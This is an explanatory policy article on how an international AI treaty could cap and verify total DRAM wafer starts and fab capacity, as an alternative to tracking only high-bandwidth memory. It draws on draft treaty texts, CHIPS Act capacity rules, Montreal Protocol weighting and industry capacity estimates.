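# Verifying total DRAM wafer output under an AI treaty, compared with tracking memory by type

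## Memory chips, wafers and the case for counting the total

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips hold whatever a computer's processor is currently using. Phones, laptops and servers all contain DRAM, and so do AI accelerators, which are processors built for AI calculations and sold with memory attached. An accelerator is of little use without memory, so governments that wanted a treaty limiting AI hardware could check the supply of memory as well as processors.

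Inspectors could monitor DRAM in two ways. Type tracking follows particular kinds of DRAM, above all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), from the factory to the buyer. Wafer counting covers all kinds together. Inspectors would verify how many silicon wafers the world's DRAM factories, or fabs, start processing each month (their wafer starts) and how many they could start with their existing tools and cleanrooms (their installed capacity). Published treaty proposals lean towards type tracking. The case for wafer counting depends on how fabs make memory and how well accelerators can perform without HBM.

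### What memory does in an accelerator

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. To produce each token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, the accelerator has to read weights from memory and multiply them with the data it is processing. Memory capacity limits how large a model can be and how many users' conversations fit beside it. Memory bandwidth limits how many bytes reach the processor each second. AI chips often sit idle waiting for data, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994.

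All DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. A transistor controls access to the capacitor, and the chip must keep rewriting the charge because it leaks away. The types of DRAM differ mainly in how they connect to the processor. DDR comes on modules that plug into the motherboards of PCs and servers. LPDDR (low-power DDR) runs at lower voltages, and manufacturers solder it close to the processor in phones and thin laptops. GDDR chips sit around the processor of a graphics card and run each data line very fast, which uses more power.

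HBM is a stack of DRAM dies, which are individual chips cut from a wafer. Vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias run through the stack to a logic die at the bottom. The stack sits beside the processor on a shared piece of silicon called the interposer. This closeness allows many more data lines. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 for a DDR5 module, according to Valyu's *Global DRAM Industry*.

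| Type | Data lines | Common speed per line (Gbit/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Main market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3, one stack | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | AI accelerators |
| GDDR7, one chip | 32 | 32 | 128 | Graphics cards |
| LPDDR5X, one 64-line package | 64 | 8.5 | 68 | Phones, thin laptops |
| DDR5, one module | 64 | 6.4 | 51 | PCs, servers |

Bandwidth in the table is calculated as the number of lines times the speed, divided by eight. Most of these memory types also come in faster grades. A designer who needs more bandwidth can attach more chips, up to the limits of space, wiring and power. HBM's advantage is that it delivers high bandwidth from a small area. Nvidia's H100 accelerator gets 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) from its HBM, and the later H200 gets 4.8 TB/s.

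### From blank wafer to memory chip

A DRAM fab starts with a blank wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 mm across. Turning it into chips takes hundreds of steps, as Isaacs (2025) told the US Senate's finance committee, but most belong to one repeating cycle. Machines lay a thin film over the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive material. A lithography tool shines light through a mask, a plate carrying the pattern for one layer. Chemicals wash away part of the coating, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film below. Then the fab cleans the wafer and starts on the next layer. It builds the transistors first, then the capacitors, then the metal wiring.

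Some months later, the wafer carries hundreds or more identical dies. Machines test each die with fine probes, switch in spare rows and columns of memory where they find faults, and record which dies are beyond repair. For DDR, LPDDR and GDDR, a saw then cuts the wafer apart, and a packaging plant seals the good dies, singly or a few together, and tests them again. HBM requires more steps, because manufacturers must also make holes in the wafers for the through-silicon vias, fill them with copper, and grind the wafers thin enough to stack. One packaging line then stacks and bonds the dies and tests the stack, and another mounts it beside the processor.

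Before the vias are made, the four types share nearly everything: the blank wafers, the lithography and etching tools, the basic memory cell and often the process node (the generation of manufacturing technology). Micron, one of the three large DRAM makers, has made HBM3E, GDDR7, LPDDR5X and DDR5 all on its 1-beta node. The types differ in their mask sets, the full collection of patterned plates for each chip design. The masks differ most in the circuits around the memory cells, which move data on and off the chip.

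An inspector who counts blank wafers as they enter production counts all four types at once and does not need to see the masks, which are among a chipmaker's more closely guarded secrets. To find out how many of those wafers will become HBM, the inspector has to look at the masks, the via and stacking lines, or the finished goods.

Memory makers use this flexibility. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, describes them moving wafer capacity away from commodity DRAM as AI demand grows. American export officials faced the same overlap in December 2024. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists HBM as the restricted memory product, but the accompanying list of restricted manufacturing equipment covers tools for DRAM in general as well as HBM.

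### What published proposals would monitor

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest AI training runs and keeps clusters of accelerators in monitored facilities. Article VI, on production, would have a technical body coordinate monitoring of the plants that make AI chips, beginning at fabrication. It names HBM production, logic chip production, testing, packaging and assembly as the activities to monitor. Production must stop where tracking is not feasible. A later paragraph lets the coalition's executive council cap the yearly output of AI chips, so that no country can build up enough spare production to break out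 of the treaty quickly.

The notes to the article suggest starting with HBM production, logic dies and the steps after them, along with key inputs such as EUV lithography machines, the most advanced kind, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The list omits GDDR, LPDDR and DDR. Negotiators could still add them, since the draft leaves the definition of "relevant hardware" to an annex. But the notes propose recognising current AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity, which an accelerator would lack if it used several hundred gigabytes of phone memory instead. Inspectors would have to recognise it by its matrix-multiplication circuits, which the notes also mention. The memory chips themselves would presumably count as non-AI chips, which Article VI lets move freely between members.

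The draft is broader further along the supply chain. Article II defines the clusters that must be in declared facilities by their computing power or accelerator memory, with the threshold set at the equivalent of sixteen H100s. For memory, this is 1,280 GB of any type. The treaty therefore covers a large cluster built on LPDDR, but the check at the fab misses its memory, which matters if someone is building the cluster in secret.

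The rest of the literature also pays little attention to ordinary memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals, including the one by Scher and colleagues. Six of the eight include tracking chip production, three include inspections of fabs and two include a cap on the number of chips. No category concerns ordinary memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is workable because the supply chain is so narrow, with only three firms making HBM. They cover only AI accelerators and leave consumer GPUs (graphics processors) and CPUs to later research. Consumer graphics cards use GDDR, so this scope excludes that memory too. They expect consumer GPUs to become a problem eventually, because as hardware and training methods improve, a given amount of computing can run on consumer GPUs and scattered machines.

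No published proposal to count every DRAM wafer appears to exist as of December 2026. Wafer counting is best described as an extension of existing proposals, and most of its parts are already in print:

- *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists silicon wafers among the material inputs that governments could control, and inspections that hold a fab to a maximum number of chips.
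- Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have inspectors check that chip plants have the manufacturing capacity they claim.
- *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches accounting reports, monitored perimeters and instruments on the production line at leading fabs, and labels the sketch hypothetical.

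All of these target AI chips or the equipment and materials used to make them. The added step is to apply them to memory fabs without tracking which type of memory each wafer becomes.

### Accelerators without HBM

That step is worth taking only if accelerators can do useful work with memory other than HBM. Most of the market still relies on HBM, and according to AI Frontiers, every major AI chip maker uses it, including Huawei. The accelerators that use other memory are mostly new, and their makers intend them for inference, which means running finished models.

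Qualcomm's Dragonfly AI200 carries 768 GB of LPDDR per card, more than five times the memory of an H200. Two cards hold 1,536 GB, enough to cross the memory threshold in Article II of the draft treaty. Amir (2026) reports in *Qualcomm targets Nvidia, AMD, Huawei with Dragonfly AI accelerator rack* that a full rack has 43 TB of LPDDR5X, which works out to 56 cards. The card is barely on the market. Qualcomm and the cloud company Cirrascale opened it to select customers for evaluation on 17 November 2026, according to the WebWire press release *Qualcomm and Cirrascale Collaborate to Advance Next-Generation, Energy-Efficient AI Inference*.

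Intel's Crescent Island is at a similar stage. Mohan and Jiang (2026), in *Crescent Island*, told the Hot Chips conference in August that Intel's own card has 160 GB of LPDDR5X, a type of memory designed for phones, and that partners can build versions with up to 480 GB. Intel then expected to deliver samples before the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *32 ядра Xe3P и до 480 Гбайт памяти LPDDR5X* (2026). In October it gave the product its market name, the GPU D-Series. Killian (2026), in *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*, reports 1.5 TB/s of bandwidth over 1,280 data lines, which is a little under half the H100's bandwidth.

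The GDDR example is smaller, and customers can already buy it. Intel's Arc B-series graphics processors use GDDR6, and the version that Mohan and Jiang compared with Crescent Island has 24 GB. Intel scheduled sales of the Arc Pro B70, a workstation card from the same family, to start on 25 March 2026 and advertises the card for AI inference.

Mohan and Jiang argue that the need for memory capacity no longer grows with the need for bandwidth, which would explain why someone might accept half the bandwidth. Many newer models are sparse, so each token passes through only a few of the model's parts. Between Llama 2 70B and Kimi K2, two openly released models, the bytes that an accelerator must hold grew 7.5 times, while the bytes it must read per token fell 4.4 times. The sparse models on their chart require reading between 3 and 78 GB per token. At 1.5 TB/s, that limits one user to between roughly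 19 tokens a second, which is slow but usable, and 500. Reading the stored record of the conversation also takes bandwidth, so the real limits are lower.

Both are Intel engineers presenting an LPDDR card, which is a reason to discount their claims somewhat. Serving many users at once also weakens the effect, because different users' tokens use different parts of the model and the accelerator has to read more of it. Inference cards may also matter less under a treaty like the draft, whose hard limits fall on training. They should probably still matter somewhat, because reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, uses inference to generate millions of attempts for a grader to score.

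### The substitution argument

Suppose a country's fabs start 100,000 DRAM wafers a month and use 30,000 of them for HBM. (The numbers are invented.) If a treaty cuts HBM to 10,000, the fabs can use the other 20,000 for LPDDR or GDDR, and accelerator designers who can no longer get enough HBM have a reason to buy those chips instead. If negotiators then restrict LPDDR too, demand moves to GDDR or DDR. A limit of 100,000 on total monthly DRAM wafer starts covers all of these substitutions without requiring negotiators to predict them.

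Foreseeing them would be hard. Qualcomm's next accelerator, the AI250, uses a memory called High Bandwidth Compute (HBC), which the company presents as a cheaper alternative to HBM4. *Qualcomm validates HBC memory architecture, targets AI250 samples in 1H27* (Liang, 2026) reports that samples are due in the first half of 2027. *Qualcomm's HBC Silicon Passes the Lab. Volume Is the Real Test* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes HBC as LPDDR dies stacked directly on the accelerator's base die. Qualcomm estimates that HBC has 18 times the effective bandwidth of LPDDR5X, but no outsider has measured it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a treaty that lists HBM would cover HBC, but the memory is made from DRAM wafers in either case.

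Designs also change memory type midway through development. Nvidia announced its Rubin CPX in 2025 with GDDR7, but Schilling, in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7*, now reports that it will come in early 2027 with HBM4. The switch was towards HBM, as one would expect while HBM is legal to buy, but it suggests that designers can reconsider which type of memory to use.

Buyers have already exploited a gap in how export controls define memory. The American controls of December 2024 covered loose HBM stacks but not HBM already built into AI chips. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies responded by lightly attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that customers in China could remove it. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis judges that this route is now closed.

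The memory trade treats DRAM as one pool to some extent. Prices of all kinds of memory rose after OpenAI's 2025 supply agreements, and Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional* attributes the rise to how far memory products can substitute for one another. The size of those agreements was also reported in wafers, up to 900,000 a month according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Contrary Research doubts that reading because the South Korean official who gave the number was speaking of 2029 and did not say what OpenAI would buy before then.

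The argument for counting total DRAM wafers is weaker on the demand side than on the supply side. Fabs can clearly move wafers between types of DRAM, but it is uncertain whether accelerator buyers would switch types in large numbers, because no one has yet imposed a tight worldwide limit on HBM, and the substitutes now available are slower, new and built for inference. If a limit on HBM pushed a secret project onto hardware half as fast, many negotiators would consider that a success. Buyers could also switch away from DRAM. Cerebras and Groq have built accelerators that rely mainly on SRAM, which sits on the processor itself and would not show up in a count of DRAM wafers.

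Counting DRAM wafers also has the drawback of covering the memory in every phone, laptop and server. A treaty that tracks only HBM would deal almost entirely with AI companies, because four chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, took 92 percent of the world's HBM in 2025, according to Epoch AI figures in The Wire China's *Amid a Global Memory Chip Supply Crunch, Is China the Answer* (2026). Counting wafers would have little effect on phone buyers, but a cap on wafer output could hurt them at a time when memory is already short.

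## Deciding what the treaty limits and in what unit

Governments that agree to count DRAM wafers must still decide what to promise. They could promise to declare how many wafers their fabs start, to keep that number below a cap, or to keep the fabs' installed capacity below a cap. They also need to choose a unit. Wafer starts are the most obvious option, but there are others. American officials faced much the same choice in 2023, when they had to define chipmaking capacity for a subsidy programme, and chip companies' objections to their first definition are public.

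### Declaring output, capping it, or capping capacity

A duty to declare requires each government to report its fabs' wafer starts, which inspectors then check, but it does not limit production. Suppose a country declares 100,000 wafer starts a month and inspectors find nothing wrong. They can conclude that the declaration is accurate for the fabs they know about, but the country may still double production next year as long as it reports the increase. Declarations can help expose cheating, because if the country's products contain more DRAM than its declared wafers and imports could supply, someone has hidden a fab or falsified its records. They also provide the starting figure that a later cap would need.

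An output cap lets inspectors conclude that the known fabs stayed within the limit during the period they checked, but they learn little about the following month. If the imaginary country has tools for 150,000 wafers a month and starts only 100,000, it complies fully, but as soon as it leaves the treaty it can start another 50,000 a month, or 600,000 over a year. Because idle tools are expensive, no memory maker would choose to leave a third of a fab unused for long while customers were waiting, so inspectors who found that pattern would want to know who was paying for it.

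A cap on installed capacity covers idle tools as well as running ones. With a ceiling of 105,000 wafer starts a month, the same country could add only 5,000 until it had built and equipped more space. Inspectors could also put an upper bound on output without watching every wafer, since a fab cannot run above its capacity for long. But capacity has to be estimated from how many tools the fab has, how many hours they work and how many steps each product needs, so two honest engineers could reach different figures for the same fab. Counting the lithography tools would narrow the gap.

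A capacity cap therefore seems better suited to preventing a build-up of spare production capacity than the yearly output cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar worry. They allowed Iran to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at its Natanz plant, which limited the speed of enrichment, and required it to keep its stock of low-enriched uranium under 300 kg.

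For DRAM, the best combination is probably a capacity cap and a duty to declare wafer starts. While memory is in short supply, fabs run nearly full, so a capacity cap also limits output. A separate output cap would matter mainly if negotiators wanted production well below existing capacity but could not persuade governments to scrap the tools.

### The candidate units

| Unit | What inspectors check | How a fab could make more memory within the limit |
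|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | Blank wafers entering production | Denser node, better yield |
| Finished wafers | Wafers leaving the last step, and scrap | The same, or reporting good wafers as scrap |
| Cleanroom area | Floor space | Denser node, better yield, faster tools |
| Bits | Die design, dies per wafer, yield | Understating the yield |
| Node-weighted wafers | Wafer starts and the node of each | Better yield, or more density within a node |

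The number of wafers a fab starts differs from the number it finishes because some are scrapped along the way. Finished wafers are closer to the real supply of memory, but a fab can evade a limit on them by reporting good wafers as scrap. If the treaty counts starts, every wafer uses up part of the allowance when it enters production, even if it is later scrapped. Inspectors also get the figure some months sooner. They should collect both numbers, since the gap between them should match the scrap plus the change in the number of wafers still in process. The treaty still needs to define starts carefully, because fabs also run test wafers to check their tools, and if these are exempt, a fab could report real production as test wafers.

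Cleanroom area is the floor area of the dust-free halls that house the tools. Inspectors can measure it in an afternoon, and satellites can photograph a new building, but it only roughly indicates the number of wafers. Newer nodes usually take more steps, and therefore more tools per wafer, so a fab that upgrades can start fewer wafers in the same hall and still produce more memory.

Memory makers forecast their supply in bits, which are also closer to what an AI developer needs. To check a limit in bits, however, inspectors would have to know yields, which companies guard about as closely as their masks. A bit cap would also count HBM the same as any other memory, and HBM usually sells for more per bit, so companies would have a reason to fill their allowance with it. Under a wafer cap, each bit of HBM would use more of the allowance than a bit of DDR5 made on the same node, because HBM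 dies give up some of their area to through-silicon vias and extra circuits, leaving fewer bits per wafer.

### How memory output grows under a flat wafer cap

Wafer starts have one serious weakness as a unit, because manufacturers shrink the memory cell with each new node and fit more bits on the same wafer. A hypothetical fab might have a cap of 100,000 wafer starts a month and get 1,000 good 2 GB dies, or 2 TB of memory, from each wafer. If each new node adds 30 percent more bits per wafer, about what Micron advertised for its 1-gamma node over 1-beta, the fab could make more memory each time without exceeding the cap.

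| | Starting node | One node later | Two nodes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per wafer (TB) | 2.00 | 2.60 | 3.38 |
| Monthly memory from 100,000 wafers (TB) | 200,000 | 260,000 | 338,000 |
| Wafers needed for 200,000 TB | 100,000 | 76,900 | 59,200 |

The fab stays within its cap, but its monthly memory output rises by 69 percent. To hold output steady, negotiators would have to lower the cap to about 59,000 wafers, a cut of about 12 percent a year if a new node arrived every two years. A flat cap might slightly speed up the growth in memory per wafer, because a company that cannot add wafers can raise output only by improving density and yield.

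Some growth in memory output may be acceptable, since phone and PC makers also want more memory each year. If negotiators want less growth, the treaty can lower the wafer limit on a fixed schedule or weight each wafer by its node. A schedule is easier to inspect because inspectors don't have to determine each wafer's node, but negotiators would have to guess density gains years ahead.

### How American officials defined capacity

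The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the US Commerce Department $39 billion to attract chip plants to the United States. The act's conditions, known as guardrails, barred recipients for ten years from a "material expansion" of their chipmaking capacity in certain countries, including China. If a company broke this rule, the department could reclaim its whole award. The guardrails mattered a lot to Samsung and SK hynix, the two large South Korean memory makers, because both run plants in China.

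In its first draft, from March 2023, the department measured a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month. Any added space or equipment that raised capacity by more than 5 percent would count as a material expansion. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents nearly all American chipmakers by revenue, objected that production varies with demand from quarter to quarter and asked for a yearly average.

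The association also found two different baselines in the draft. One passage defined an existing fab by its designed capacity, and another by its capacity when the company signed its agreement with the department. The association pointed out that most fabs do not always run at their designed capacity, because some are still ramping up, some are waiting for tools, and some have too few customers. Under the second definition, a fab whose company signed during a slump might have broken the 5 percent limit just by returning to full production.

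Another complaint was that a company could exceed the limit just by replacing worn-out machines, because new tools typically process more wafers than the ones they replace and the old models are often no longer on sale. The association wanted the department to count only new space and new production lines, partly because officials can identify a physical expansion more easily than a rise in output. It also asked for a threshold of 10 percent. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Submits Opinions on Semiconductor Act to US... Including Samsung and Hynix* reported that people in the Korean chip industry believed their government had asked for the same threshold. The Korean industry association wanted the department to demand fewer documents that could expose trade secrets, and treaty inspectors should expect similar requests.

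The department conceded much of this in its final rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (September 2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency in the department that runs the programme. The rule now measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per year. A material expansion is an increase of more than 5 percent due to an added cleanroom, production line or other physical space, and a series of small additions counts together. The department assesses each fab's historical capacity, then writes a baseline into the company's agreement. For a fab still under construction or modernisation, officials may enter the planned capacity or a lower figure.

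Officials said they based the definition on cleanroom space because its size indicates how much a fab can produce. Unlike monthly wafer starts, it does not ordinarily fluctuate, and it stays the same when a company upgrades equipment in the normal course of business. They also called it "substantially easier to monitor", which would help prevent evasion. They accepted the yearly measure because it smooths out unusually high or low months. They kept the 5 percent figure despite complaints from some companies that it would in practice freeze a fab's capacity for ten years, which is roughly what Congress intended.

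Older chips get easier terms. DRAM counts as old if its half-pitch (half the distance between repeating lines on the chip) is more than 18 nanometres. A fab making such DRAM can expand by just under 10 percent, and by more if customers in the host country use at least 85 percent of its output by value. Chips with through-silicon vias never count as old, so HBM gets no easier terms on any node. In effect, the department added a crude weighting by node and a little tracking by type to a rule about total capacity.

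Companies also objected to having to follow chips to their users for the 85 percent test. They said this was "difficult, if not impossible" because chips pass through long chains of distributors, and asked to report where they ship the chips instead. The department refused, saying that companies could develop the means to find out. Type tracking would depend on similar information, although HBM goes to far fewer customers than ordinary chips do.

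The September definition described expansion only as an increase at an existing facility, so a reader could conclude that a company was free to build a new fab in China. In an amendment under the same title, published in the Federal Register (2023) on 28 December, the department called this an unintended effect and added the construction of any new facility to the definition. Treaty drafters could easily make the same mistake if they start from a list of existing fabs.

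In February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* (2023) still measured fab capacity in wafer starts per year, and its entry on *Material expansion* (2023) still had the December text. In June 2026, the code still included the 10 percent limit for older fabs, under *Significant renovations*, and the ten-year *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*.

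### Where a treaty would have to be stricter

Negotiators could copy the written baselines and treat new cleanroom space as a warning sign. Tool upgrades would be harder to handle because the rule counts growth only if it comes from added space. A company that fits faster tools into an existing hall and starts 20 percent more wafers has not carried out a material expansion. The department's commentary is not entirely consistent on this point. It implies that upgrades can sometimes count, since officials wrote that companies may upgrade their lines if overall capacity does not increase, and that the 5 percent leaves enough room for ordinary upgrades.

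The United States can tolerate some vagueness here because it controls the tools separately. In 2025 it revoked waivers for Samsung and SK hynix, which now need a licence each time they buy American chipmaking equipment for their plants in Xi'an and Wuxi, the journalist Igor Patrick reported. Even so, both companies are spending more on equipment through 2027 to improve existing NAND flash lines at their Chinese plants (Wang 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks*). NAND flash is memory that keeps data when the power is off. Inspectors who checked only floor space would miss whatever these upgrades add, so they would also have to count tools.

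The 5 percent tolerance may be too generous for a treaty. It would let a fab with 100,000 wafer starts a month make 60,000 extra wafers a year. At 2 TB each, those wafers would hold 120,000 TB of memory, while the draft treaty's threshold for a monitored cluster is 1.28 TB.

A yearly count would also let a country produce wafers early without exceeding its limit. A fab with a yearly allowance of 1.2 million wafers and tools for 150,000 a month could use up the allowance in eight months. Its government could then leave the treaty with 400,000 more wafers than a steady pace would have produced, a third of its yearly allowance. Inspectors could instead total the previous twelve months' output at the end of each month. This would still smooth out monthly variation, and if the fab was already at its limit, a surge would put it over in the first month.

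The department expected few violations and estimated that reviewing companies' notifications would cost about $110,000 a year. Officials reasoned that an expansion was unlikely to go unnoticed because new capacity needs expensive equipment, takes several years to bring into operation, and is widely reported in the trade press. This is convincing for companies that want to keep their subsidies. A government with a secret fab would not disclose it to the trade press, but it would still have to obtain the equipment.

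### Bonded wafers

The rule makes an exception for wafer bonding, in which a manufacturer processes two wafers separately and then joins them face to face so that their metal contacts meet. In flash memory, one wafer typically carries the memory cells and the other the circuits that control them. HBM makers generally stack individual dies instead, so wafer bonding does not change the wafer count at an HBM fab.

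Bonding is commercially important in flash, and its use may spread. The Chinese flash maker YMTC calls its version Xtacking. *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes a draft Chinese rule that would require companies to get a licence to export the bonding technology. The draft also covers DRAM.

When a fab bonds wafers in pairs, two wafer starts become one stacked wafer. Companies told the US Commerce Department that a bonding fab's output is therefore far smaller than its number of starts, and the department agreed to count stacked wafers instead. In a treaty, the same exception could double a country's allowance. A fab with a cap of 100,000 wafers could switch to bonding, start 200,000 and report 100,000 stacked wafers. The US definition has no conversion rate for a fab that changes method, although the department records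 each bonding fab's capacity in its agreement with the company. A treaty could avoid the problem by counting every wafer before bonding.

A smaller remaining problem is that DRAM makers could fit more bits on each counted wafer by moving the control circuits to a separate wafer and bonding the two together. The DRAM fab could then use the whole surface of its own wafers for memory cells. If control circuits had taken up a third of each die, each counted wafer would hold 50 percent more bits without a finer node. Another company could make the control wafer, perhaps in a processor fab outside the DRAM count. Negotiators could count both wafers or treat the bonded design as a new node with a higher weight.

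### Weighting wafers by node

Governments already use a weighted limit for refrigerant gases. The 2016 Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases are mostly used as coolants, and they warm the climate by very different amounts. An annex to the amendment lists each gas's warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675. Governments multiply the tonnes of each gas by its number and add up the results, and the treaty limits the total. Most rich countries have to cut their totals by 85 percent by 2036. An allowance that covers 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a would cover about 2,119 tonnes of HFC-32, so companies have a reason to switch to HFC-32, though the treaty doesn't require it.

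A DRAM treaty could treat nodes in the same way. If a wafer on the starting node counts as 1, a wafer one node later would count as 1.3 and one two nodes later as 1.69. Under a limit of 100,000 units, a fab that started 40,000 wafers on the starting node and 40,000 on the next would use 92,000 units. If it moved all production to the newest node, it could start about 59,200 wafers, the same number as in the calculation for steady memory output.

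Setting the weights might be fairly easy, because inspectors could buy each company's chips in a shop, open them and measure how many bits fit on a square millimetre, as commercial analysis firms already do. They would have to do this company by company, because node names such as 1c and 1-gamma are each maker's own labels. They would also need production records to learn how many wafers belong to each node, since a fab may run several at once. Chips that a government makes only for its own use are not sold in shops, so inspectors could apply the highest weight in the treaty to them unless the government let them examine a sample.

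A fixed weight describes the harm from a gas quite well, because a tonne of HFC-134a, for example, warms the climate by the same amount whoever releases it. A node weight corrects only for the amount of memory, so it is a poorer guide to a wafer's importance for AI. Two wafers on the same node may hold similar amounts of memory but matter very differently for AI if one becomes HBM and the other becomes DDR5 for office PCs.

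Negotiators could give HBM wafers a higher weight, but inspectors would then have to establish which wafers were HBM, and the substitution problem would return. Negotiators would also have to choose a weight for LPDDR, which goes into both phones and Qualcomm's accelerators. The right weight depends on who buys the chips, which inspectors could not learn by measuring the wafer.

The Montreal Protocol takes account of use in one case: governments don't count gas that factories use up as a raw material for other chemicals, because it never reaches the air. A DRAM treaty could similarly exclude wafers that end up in phones and PCs, but only if inspectors followed the memory to its buyers.

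## Listing the fabs and counting the wafers that enter them

To apply a capacity cap, inspectors need a register of the world's DRAM fabs. Each entry would give the owner, address, floor plan, main tools, installed capacity and monthly wafer starts. The register should also cover fabs under construction and flash fabs that their owners could convert to DRAM.

The companies that make DRAM are easy to identify. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron own most of the world's DRAM capacity, and CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, owns most of the rest. Nanya, Winbond and Powerchip in Taiwan are much smaller. It is harder to know how many wafers each company processes, because outsiders have to estimate this from company statements, suppliers and the trade press.

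### Estimates from outside

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimated in June how much capacity the four largest DRAM makers would have by the end of the year. Its figures add up to 2.05 million wafers a month. *DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail* (Rißka) reports that an analyst at the research firm Citrini put the same four companies at about 2 million a few weeks later.

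Estimates for individual companies differ more. The South Korean news outlet The Bell expected SK hynix to reach 620,000 wafers a month by the fourth quarter of 2026 and Samsung to reach the mid-600,000s, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity in 2H26 to Match Samsung* (2025). *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month* (Li, 2026) gives the same figure for CXMT as Wang and his co-authors.

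| Maker | Wafers a month, end of 2026, from Wang and colleagues | Another published figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720,000 | Mid-600,000s | TrendForce |
| SK hynix | 595,000 | 620,000 | TrendForce |
| Micron | 385,000 | – | – |
| CXMT | 350,000 | 350,000 | Li |
| All four | 2,050,000 | About 2,000,000 | Rißka |

The forecasts for 2027 give a rough figure for the smaller makers, which the world total has to include. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have a capacity of 420,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, or about 17 percent of the world's capacity, which implies a world total of 2.47 million. Their forecasts for the four large companies add up to 2.32 million, leaving about 150,000 for everyone else. If the small makers have about the same capacity now, the world's capacity in late 2026 is around 2.2 million wafers a month. The trade press described OpenAI's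 reported 900,000 wafers as nearly 40 percent of world output, which implies a similar total.

The two figures for Samsung differ by about 70,000 wafers a month, or roughly 10 percent. SK hynix's new M15X fab in Cheongju should reach 50,000 a month by the end of 2026, so the uncertainty about Samsung is larger than the capacity of an entire new fab. It is also more than four times the initial capacity of Winbond's Kaohsiung fab, which TrendForce (2025) lists as 15,000.

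Some of this spread comes from timing, since the forecasts were eight months apart, and some comes from loose definitions. The TrendForce article on SK hynix uses "input", "output" and "capacity" for what seems to be the same quantity. Citrini's 2 million is a theoretical maximum. According to another TrendForce (2025) article, Samsung's reported target of 200,000 wafers a month on its newest node counts equipment as the company sets it up, so actual starts would come later. A single definition in the treaty would remove part of the disagreement before any inspections.

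Some published figures are also wrong. TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (July 2026) credits Citrini with a figure twice as high as everyone else's. If CXMT made 720,000 wafers a month and, as the Citrini analyst believes, still trailed Micron slightly, Samsung and SK hynix would have to share less than 600,000 of the 2 million. The number may cover a quarter, which would make it 240,000 a month, close to the 265,000 that Wang and colleagues estimate for the end of 2025.

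Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because analysts read one another's work and sometimes buy the same data. For example, TrendForce sells wafer-start figures for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in its report *High Server DRAM Demand Drives Expansion by Major Suppliers*, and two newspapers that print similar numbers may both have bought that report.

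### What companies disclose

CXMT applied to list its shares in Shanghai in December 2025, which made it publish far more about itself than before. *上市保荐书* (2025), the letter from its sponsoring bank, states that the company has three 300 mm fabs in Hefei and Beijing and ranks their combined capacity fourth in the world. The company reported using 95.73 percent of its capacity in 2025, up from 87.06 percent in 2023. Applying the 2025 rate to the outside estimate of 265,000 wafers a month would mean about 254,000 wafer starts a month. This figure is rough because the rate is an average for a year in which capacity was growing.

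The prospectus of CXMT (长鑫科技), *招股说明书* (2025), includes accounts that Deloitte audited. CXMT's buildings and equipment were worth 68 billion yuan at the end of 2022 and 172 billion in the middle of 2025. From 2022 to 2024, the company spent 150 billion yuan on plant and other long-term assets.

Accounting rules make it hard to convert sums like these into wafer counts. CXMT writes off its machines over five to eight years, Samsung over five and SK hynix over five to fifteen. Under CXMT's rules, a tool that cost 100 million yuan has a book value after two years of 62 million on the shortest schedule and 76 million on the longest. Two companies with identical fabs could therefore report quite different values for them.

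The prospectus also identifies some subsidiaries only by letters such as "Company A". A treaty register would need their real names and addresses, because one of them might own a fab or a warehouse full of tools.

Market shares are no easier to convert into wafer counts. CXMT had 7.67 percent of world DRAM sales in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026). Wang and colleagues put its share of the bits shipped in 2025 at 9 percent, and its share of world wafer capacity that year at 13 percent in one paragraph and 11 percent in the next. A company with older nodes needs more wafers to make the same amount of memory, so one would expect the wafer share to be the highest of the three, but it is hard to tell from outside how much higher.

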